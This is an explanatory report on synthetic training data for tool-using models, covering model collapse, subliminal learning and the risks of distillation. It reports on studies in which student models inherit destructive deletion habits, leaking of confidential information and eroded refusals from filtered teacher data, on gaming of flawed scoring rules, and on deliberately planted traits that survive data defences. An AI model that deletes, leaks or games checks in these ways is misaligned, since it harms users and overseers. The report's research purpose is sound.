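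The researchers measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where a lower figure means better predictions. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. When later rounds of training kept none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, it rose only slightly. The models in that second setup also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

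Later models generated a larger share of sequences that were likely under the first model, but also a growing minority that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition does not seem to have caused the decline, because discouraging it doubled the perplexity.

The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the narrowing worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling one at random, so unlikely but valid continuations had little chance of entering the data.

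### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the version without original data, each new dataset replaced the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with accumulation, in which each round adds new data to everything already collected.

They analysed linear regression, where a model predicts a number from $d$ inputs. The original data are $T$ examples whose answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each fitted model then writes $T$ new answers, with fresh noise, for the next round. If new data replace the old, the error after $n$ rounds (beyond the unavoidable noise) is

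$$\frac{\sigma^2d}{T-d-1}\times n.$$

If the data accumulate, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{i^2}.$$

The data from round $i$ are one part in $i$ of the dataset when they enter, so their noise adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. A third option replaces the data but generates more each time, to match the size of the accumulated set. In multiples of the first round's error, the results are:

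| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a larger set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

After ten rounds, replacing the old data with new model-generated data gives more than six times the error of adding the new data to the old. Much of the improvement from accumulating data comes from having a larger dataset, but only accumulation keeps the error bounded.

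The team found a similar pattern when it trained small language models from scratch on children's stories. A 9-million-parameter model had a loss of 1.82 after the first round. By the fourth round, the loss was 2.39 with replacement, 2.18 with larger replacements and 1.74 with accumulation. Replacement was far more harmful when the models wrote less randomly, with the loss reaching 5.82 by the fourth round at a sampling temperature of 0.3 instead of 1.0.

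Rare cases can disappear even when the average loss is stable. In another of the team's experiments, models generated pictures of faces. Accumulating data preserved major differences, such as gender, but the pictures no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

### The cost of a small synthetic share

Bounded error is a modest standard, because more data should normally make a model better. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked whether a model keeps improving as its dataset grows if a fixed share of that dataset is synthetic. For linear regression with $n$ examples in total, they found an error of approximately

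$$\frac{\sigma^2d}{n}+p^2c^2,$$

where $p$ is the synthetic share and $c^2$ measures how far the synthetic answers are from the true ones. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

Suppose there are 100 inputs, $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, and 10% of the data is synthetic. With 10,000 examples, each term is 0.01, so the error is 0.02. With a million examples, the error is still 0.0101, whereas real data alone would bring it down to 0.0001. If only 1% of the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.0001. Dohmatob and colleagues are therefore right that even 1% eventually stops the error from falling, but by then the error is very low. Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not remove the problem, and with plenty of real data, the best weight for them approaches zero.

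This result is compatible with the one for accumulation. After ten rounds of accumulation, the regression error is 1.55 times its first-round value. If the added answers had been real, it would have fallen to a tenth of that value. Accumulation thus keeps the error from growing without limit but doesn't reduce it as the same amount of real data would.

Experiments with language models have not fully confirmed the formula. When Dohmatob and colleagues mixed generated stories into the training data of a 124-million-parameter model, the model improved more slowly as the dataset grew, but they did not observe the eventual plateau they expected. The "original" stories in both teams' experiments also came from language models, so the harm comes from a mismatch between the training and test data, not from the training data being synthetic.

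### Which assumptions are realistic

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some definitions include any increase in error, some require error to grow without limit, and others refer to a loss of variety or of rare cases. Two teams with the same results can therefore disagree about whether a model has collapsed.

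Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming forecasts are based on false assumptions about pre-training, the initial training on web text. Developers don't discard existing web data after each model, their datasets are growing, and their filters are improving. The researchers therefore expect no catastrophic rise in error, but they expect models to lose some rare cases. They can't say how many or how quickly. Two of the four authors had also worked on the accumulation study, so their assessment of it is not independent.

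Their timescale argument has a similar limit. In a simple model like the customer-request one, the time to total collapse is proportional to the amount of data, so developers using web-scale datasets could train trillions of models before noticing it. But a kind of request with only three examples could disappear within ten rounds, however long total collapse would take.

Replacement is also a more realistic assumption for tool use than for pre-training. STaR and Tool-R0, for example, trained on newly generated data in each round, and a developer has to choose to keep the older examples.

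The kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined a single round of large-scale training. Most of the benefits came from rephrasing existing text with a model. Textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text, and showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. By analogy, rewording a real customer's request may be safer than inventing one, because the facts and the customer's purpose still come from outside the model.

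In many tool-use datasets, a fixed teacher generates the data once and a student trains on it, so there is no loop. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if that data comes only from stable sources. A student trained by a fixed teacher still inherits the teacher's mistakes and gaps, but they don't grow from round to round.

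### Collapse caused by a random seed

Some of the fastest declines may have a simpler cause. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced a rapid loss of variety to the random numbers used to generate the data. A program called a sampler uses these numbers to pick each token according to the model's probabilities. Developers often make runs repeatable by giving the sampler a seed, a number that fixes its random choices.

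In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the sampler draws a random number for each possible token, divides the token's probability by it, and picks the token with the highest result. If a whole batch of requests has the same seed, every request gets the same random numbers at the same step. A token with a probability of 5% is normally picked in 5% of requests, but if its random number is 0.01, where the average is 1, it is picked in about 83% of them. Training on the generated text makes the token more probable, and if the next round uses the same seed, the same random number raises its chances again.

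Liu and Han tested this with StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. In each round it continued passages from Wikipedia, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on 2,100 of the results. The table gives the share of four-word phrases that were unique:

| Seeds | At the start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One for all requests, the same every round | 98.1% | 15.2% |
| One for all requests, new every round | 98.1% | 95.5% |
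| One per request, the same every round | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| One per request, new every round | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In the first case, one phrase ended up in every sample. Giving each request a separate seed afterwards did not fully repair the model, which still opened 46% of its samples with the phrase.

The same fault may affect published work. In data released by one study of model collapse, three quarters of the rows from one round were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times, about what a shared seed would produce. A shared seed cannot explain the results of Shumailov and colleagues, because they generated text with beam search, which makes no random draws.

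Giving each request its own seed does not prevent every kind of decline either. With separate seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three rounds. Most conditions had only one run, and all the models had between 1 and 4 billion parameters. The rapid loss also did not appear at a lower sampling temperature. Still, using separate seeds requires no extra resources, so a developer who generates thousands of customer requests in a batch has good reason to do it.

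### What a check adds

The regression results assume that nobody checks the synthetic answers. A check brings in outside information, such as the result of running a call, and makes the remaining answers more accurate. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a check has to be. Let $\phi$ be the chance that it keeps a correct answer and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. In their model, which has only two possible answers and unlimited data, training succeeds if the generator's error rate is below

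$$p_*=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

Without a check, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are equal and the limit is 50%. A judge that keeps 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones raises the limit to about 82%. At that limit, half of the answers that pass are wrong. The student can thus become perfectly accurate on data that contains many errors, as long as most of the answers that pass are correct.

Training on function calls is less tolerant of errors, because the errors tend to cluster. If the teacher and the judge both get the date order wrong, as in the flight-booking example, the dates in the data are consistently wrong even if 95% of all the examples are correct.

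The team then trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterize a matrix. The model's first answer was within 1% of the correct one 20.2% of the time. When it generated 50 candidates for each problem, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was that close only 19.2% of the time. The model often generated a good answer but did not rank it first.

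A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers from the first model did worse than the first model. When a perfect check removed the wrong answers, accuracy almost doubled. With an imperfect check, the new model beat the first once $p_*$ reached about 0.65, which corresponds to keeping every correct answer and slightly more than half of the wrong ones.

Choosing a check is harder when answers aren't simply right or wrong. In a second experiment, Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles. Llama 3 was better at this task, but selecting the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting by Llama 2's own probabilities worked better and produced a model that beat the original. Feng and colleagues suggest that this method favoured examples that were easy to learn. Llama 2 also summarized many articles that were not in its training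 data, so the articles added new information even though the model selected from its own summaries.

### What a check leaves unprotected

In both experiments, only the answers were synthetic. The questions came from outside the model, as random matrices or articles written by people. A model that also writes its own requests loses this source of variety, and checking the answers cannot restore it. In the example with 1,000 customer requests, every request was valid, so a perfect check would have accepted them all, and the requests about expired cards would have been just as likely to disappear.

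A check can also narrow the range of phrasing, because rejection sampling's bias towards easy tasks compounds over rounds. Suppose half of the simulated customers give an order number and the other half describe the item, as in "the blue bottle I bought last month". The assistant succeeds with 95% of the first group and 80% of the second, and only the successes enter the next round. If the model reproduces the shares in its training data and the success rates stay the same, the odds of a description fall by a factor of $0.80/0.95$ each round. After ten rounds, only 15% of the simulated customers describe the item.

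Strategies can disappear in the same way. An assistant might find a customer's order by its number or by searching the customer's account. If the first method succeeds slightly more often, the second gradually drops out of the data. Scores on ordinary tasks may rise as this happens, and the loss would show only when a customer doesn't know the order number.

Accumulation offers some protection because the original examples remain in the dataset, although they make up only a tenth of it after ten rounds. Another option is to draw 100 of every 1,000 requests from the original distribution. A request about an expired card then has a 26% chance of appearing among those 100, so if such requests have disappeared, they return after about four rounds on average. Permanently keeping the three original expired-card examples is simpler and more reliable. Self-Instruct did something similar by including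 human-written tasks in every prompt.

### How much applies to tool use

There is little direct evidence on tool use. The collapse experiments above used stories, encyclopedia articles, summaries, images and mathematical problems, and none involved function calls. Results from agents that train in several rounds are mixed and mostly concern accuracy. The agent in Socratic-SWE still performed better after three rounds than at the start, whereas Tool-R0's smaller models peaked early and Pan and colleagues' main agent did not improve in a second round.

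Accuracy can level off or fall for reasons other than collapse, such as the model running out of tasks at the right difficulty, learning from faulty checks or exploiting the reward. Accuracy can also rise while variety is lost, as the example with the order numbers shows.

To tell these apart, a developer would have to measure both in every round, using a fixed set of human-written requests that is never used for training. Useful measures include the overall success rate, the success rate on rare kinds of request, and the number of different tool sequences that solve each task. Counting different phrases is not enough, because in Liu and Han's experiment, one model's text turned into strings of brackets and punctuation by the third round, yet nearly all of its four-word phrases were still unique.

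## Behaviour passed from the generating model to the trained model

A model trained on another model's output can pick up behaviour beyond the task it is being taught. Suppose the model that generates training data for Mei Davis's shop tends to delete customer records when a case looks suspicious. The developer keeps only the examples where the model handled a return correctly. None of them includes a deletion, so every example passes every check. In recent experiments, models trained on data of this kind still became more likely to delete things.

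Although some inherited traits leave no visible sign in the data, a developer can find others by comparing trajectories. In *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 200 τ-bench trajectories by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One measure of its similarity to the teacher, based on the dependencies between calls, rose by 0.27 to reach 0.99, while two other similarity measures rose by only 0.05 and 0.08. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) describes a programming model that adopted every type of action its teacher used but chose among them with less variety.

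### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their paper later appeared in *Nature*. The design, part of which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated, has four steps:

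1. A teacher acquires a trait, such as a love of owls or a tendency towards harmful behaviour, through fine-tuning or an instruction in its prompt.
2. The teacher writes unrelated data: number sequences, code or reasoning traces.
3. A filter removes everything that refers to the trait.
4. A student with the same base model trains on the rest. A control student trains on data from a model without the trait.

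The replication covered number sequences but not code or reasoning traces. It confirmed the effect for animals and found a stronger one for politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B, the control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians. A student trained on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher told to love Trump mentioned him in about 78%.

The examples contain almost nothing that a filter could detect. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the sequences of a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

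The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and it was almost absent in Ministral 8B, a third model. Qwen even became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals.

### Why a shared base model matters

The original effect was reliable mainly when teacher and student had the same base model. A short mathematical argument shows why that could matter. Suppose both start from the parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher's fine-tuning has moved it by a small amount $\delta$. For a prompt $x$, let $J_x$ describe how the model's output changes with its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J_x\delta$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by $\eta J_x^{\top}J_x\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step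 size, and

$$\delta\cdot\big(\eta J_x^{\top}J_x\delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J_x\delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. A student that learns to continue number sequences like the teacher may also move towards the teacher's preference for owls. If the base models differ, $\delta$ has no counterpart in the student's parameters, so the argument gives no reason to expect transfer.

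The argument covers only one small training step and doesn't show how far the student moves. It also assumes a fine-tuned teacher. A teacher that gets its trait from a prompt has the same parameters as the student, so training would have to change the student's parameters in a way that imitates the prompt's effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) suggests that transfer often fails at this point. Its method approximately recovered the teacher's hidden prompt from the data, even when students trained on that data hardly changed.

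Transfer also depends on the training method. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, whose capacity depends on a number called the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The original Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt.

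Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. Their evidence supports this well for the small open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, which they trained through a service that does not disclose its training method.

### Transfer through tool calls

Number sequences are very different from ordinary training data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested the same idea with tools. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 150 tasks in which deleting a file or account was the right response. This teacher model then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports. They filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, such as "delet", "purg" and "wipe". They then trained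 a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

The test consisted of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the student could delete something or take a milder action. In a second version, the calls ran in a simulated environment and the student could investigate before acting. Two control students learned from teachers without the deletion habit. One teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, and the other on the deletion tasks with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

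| Student's teacher | Destructive first action, single plan | Destructive first action, running tools | Something destroyed by the end, running tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Trained to delete | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that some of the increase in the first column comes from distillation itself. Training on short plans taught all three students to act immediately, and some of those actions were destructive. When the students could investigate first, the controls' rate of destructive first actions fell nearly to the original model's, but the rate for the deleting teacher's student did not.

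Results varied greatly between training runs. Three runs of the same procedure gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in the single-plan test. The trait also appeared in a student with a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its average rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, although one of its three runs ended below the starting rate. On tasks that explicitly forbade destruction, nearly all the students followed that instruction.

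The datasets were also tiny, averaging 145 plans of about 11 words each. The result shows that tool-use data can pass on an unsafe habit even after filtering, but developers can't infer from it how large the effect would be in a dataset of a million long trajectories.

A stricter filter did not help. Dang and colleagues had a model check the remaining plans for any hint of destruction, and it flagged one plan. Students trained without that plan chose destructive actions slightly more often, at 41.8%. The researchers could not determine what transmitted the trait. If anything, the plans that passed the filter tended towards milder actions than those from the control with reversible tools.

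The filter may carry information. It removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, compared with at most three of 400 for the controls, so the student was trained on an unusual selection of tasks. But larger models showed the effect even when the filter kept most of their data.

### Harmful steps removed from a trajectory

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested longer sequences of calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 trajectories in which an agent sometimes did something harmful, such as shutting down another agent's process. For a second dataset, the same model removed the harmful steps. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset, and on several others for comparison, then placed the trained models in a simulated scenario where they could leak confidential information:

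| Training data | Attempts that leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |
| Harmless trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless trajectories by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful trajectories with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful trajectories | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made no detectable difference to the rate, but writing harmless trajectories from the start clearly lowered it. Dixit suggests that the intention behind the harmful trajectories affected the whole sequence, perhaps through the order of calls or the choice of tools.

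The reported margins of error cover variation between repeated attempts by each trained model, but not variation between training runs. Given how much Dang and colleagues' runs differed, part of the gap between 15.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The leaking test also used a single prompt, and the trajectories contained no reasoning. None of the trained models schemed in a separate set of tests, so the change was narrow.

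Both studies trained with LoRA. Whether full fine-tuning would remove the effect, as it did for number sequences, remains untested for tool calls.

### Correct answers and possible remedies

Most developers distil correct answers to ordinary questions, often into a student with a different base model. Tang and Yen (2026) tested this case in *Imprinting*. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios, one towards accepting a risk of harm to people to reach a goal and the other towards avoiding it. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the questions that both answered correctly, and trained students with different base models on the answers.

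In a separate test, the students had to choose between a business goal and people's safety. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7% of cases when trained on the cautious teacher's answers, and in 31.0% when trained on the other teacher's. For IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. Teachers built on a Mistral model had a weaker and less consistent influence.

The training data contained no tool calls, but the difference between the students also appeared in their tool use. When the safe tool kept failing and the alternative had an openly harmful name, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose the alternative more often than the other students did. The results were less consistent when the same tool had a harmless-sounding name.

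Tang and Yen tried several remedies. One masked the tokens on which the teachers disagreed. If teacher $A$ wrote the text and $B$ is the other teacher, the method sets the loss mask to 0 at each position $t$ where

$$x_t=\arg\max_x p_A(x\mid x_{<t})\ne\arg\max_x p_B(x\mid x_{<t}).$$

These made up only about 2% of the tokens and were mostly ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Masking them reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Masking the same number of random tokens did not help. To find these tokens, a developer would need a second version of the teacher without the unwanted trait.

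Rewriting the answers with another model did not reliably help either. After Granite rewrote them, the gap between the Qwen students was still 26.5 points.

After distillation, preference training on general safety examples raised harm avoidance in the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher from 28.1% to 65.5%. This was still below the 72.5% that a student of the original Qwen3 model reached with the same training. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples instead lowered harm avoidance to below 8% in every student tested.

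On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, also passes on the teacher's behaviour. Granite students avoided harm in 42.5% of cases when the cautious teacher scored their text and in 33.4% when the other teacher did.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training data can also cause unwanted behaviour that the teacher never had. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on many prompts unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Dixit cites later work suggesting that this happens because a model learns general misbehaviour more easily than misbehaviour confined to one task.

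The examples do not have to be harmful. Dixit reports that Taylor and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread after training on demonstrations of gaming a flawed scoring rule in low-stakes tasks. This suggests that trajectories that exploited a faulty verifier could have the same effect if they entered a tool-use dataset as successes, but neither study tested that.

For harmless agent trajectories there is direct evidence. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on ordinary web browsing or programming tasks, then gave them both ordinary and harmful requests. Each cell shows the rate before and after fine-tuning:

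| Model and kind of task | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
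| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning. Some of the increase comes from greater ability, since a model that can barely use a website can't do much harm with it. GLM and Qwen even refused slightly more web tasks than before. Llama shows the clearest sign of a loss of caution, because it completed many more harmful programming tasks while its success on ordinary ones stayed the same.

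Fine-tuning probably makes a model refuse less in much the same way that it teaches a model to guess instead of asking. If every training example begins with an action, the model becomes most likely to begin with an action too. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot", but afterwards the model gave high probability to words that start carrying out the task.

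Hahm and colleagues' remedy is to set those first words. Forcing every response to begin with "I can't" made Llama refuse all the harmful web tasks, but also cut its success on ordinary ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. They therefore had a model propose 100 openings over 20 rounds, and chose the one that best combined refusing harmful tasks with completing ordinary ones. The chosen openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 on programming tasks, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by 1.8 points.

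The protection is incomplete. In programming, Llama with the chosen opening refused 35.6% of harmful requests, and adding a separate safety filter raised this to 39.1%. The method also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it works only while the developer controls how each response begins.

### Finding what the examples do not show

Someone could also plant a trait in a shared dataset on purpose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed that such an attack can survive 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. They recommend examining the trained model as well as the data.

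Some methods, such as the prompt-recovery method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for a signal in the dataset as a whole. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) created a trait by adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activity, and found that the parameter changes the resulting data would cause in training correlated with that vector. Neither method has been shown to find an unknown trait in a large tool-use dataset.

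Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave on ambiguous tasks. For the shop, a developer could show both models a suspicious account and let them choose between deleting it and flagging it for review. The developer doesn't need to know how the trait passes from teacher to student, but the test finds only behaviour that the developer thinks to test.

In Dixit's experiment, harmless trajectories from two teacher models led to different rates of leaking, even though the tasks and instructions were the same. Such differences are hard to trace when a dataset mixes several teachers or doesn't name them.

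### Distillation between competing companies

Developers often distil a competitor's model, which has led to a dispute between the United States and China. An older objection, made by Gudibande and colleagues in 2023, is that a student model can imitate a proprietary model's style without gaining its underlying ability. Training on later tool-use data, filtered by executing the function calls, has measurably improved ability, though mostly on the kinds of task the data covers.

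In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were reasoning in agents, tool use and programming. If a trajectory takes about ten exchanges, MiniMax would have collected about 1.3 million trajectories, slightly fewer than the Toucan dataset contains.

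Some of the methods that Anthropic describes also appear in published research. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished response and to grade answers against a rubric. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A White House memo, reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), says that distillation lets foreign companies remove safeguards deliberately. Hahm and colleagues' results support the concern about lost safeguards, but they apply to any developer who trains on agent trajectories without refusals, with or without permission. Tang and Yen's experiments show that a cautious teacher can make a student more cautious.

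In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in addition to the three companies that Anthropic had named, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, often through resellers that hide the customer's identity, and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. According to the agencies, Moonshot AI used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

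Some dates in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in January 2025, before that period ended. The listed sources also include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the mismatch.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acts against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry also rejected the advisory, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*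 (2026).

Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). But using a model that its developer has released openly differs from collecting data from a closed service against its terms.

In November, Reuters reported that distillation in China had spread from academic experiments to industry, based on its review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. In another, researchers from the university and the delivery company Meituan used plans written by GPT-4o to train a smaller model to coordinate agents. Chinese government documents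 encourage distillation but do not tell companies to use American models.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict doing so without permission. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

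The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Counts of tokens or exchanges can't settle this, because they don't show what a model would have learned without the distilled data. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without that data, and none of these accounts includes one.

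The advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A legitimate customer who generates thousands of similar customer service conversations might be mistaken for a distiller and receive slightly worse examples without warning. The customer could catch some of the damage by running the function calls, but not changes to the reasoning or to what the assistant tells the user.
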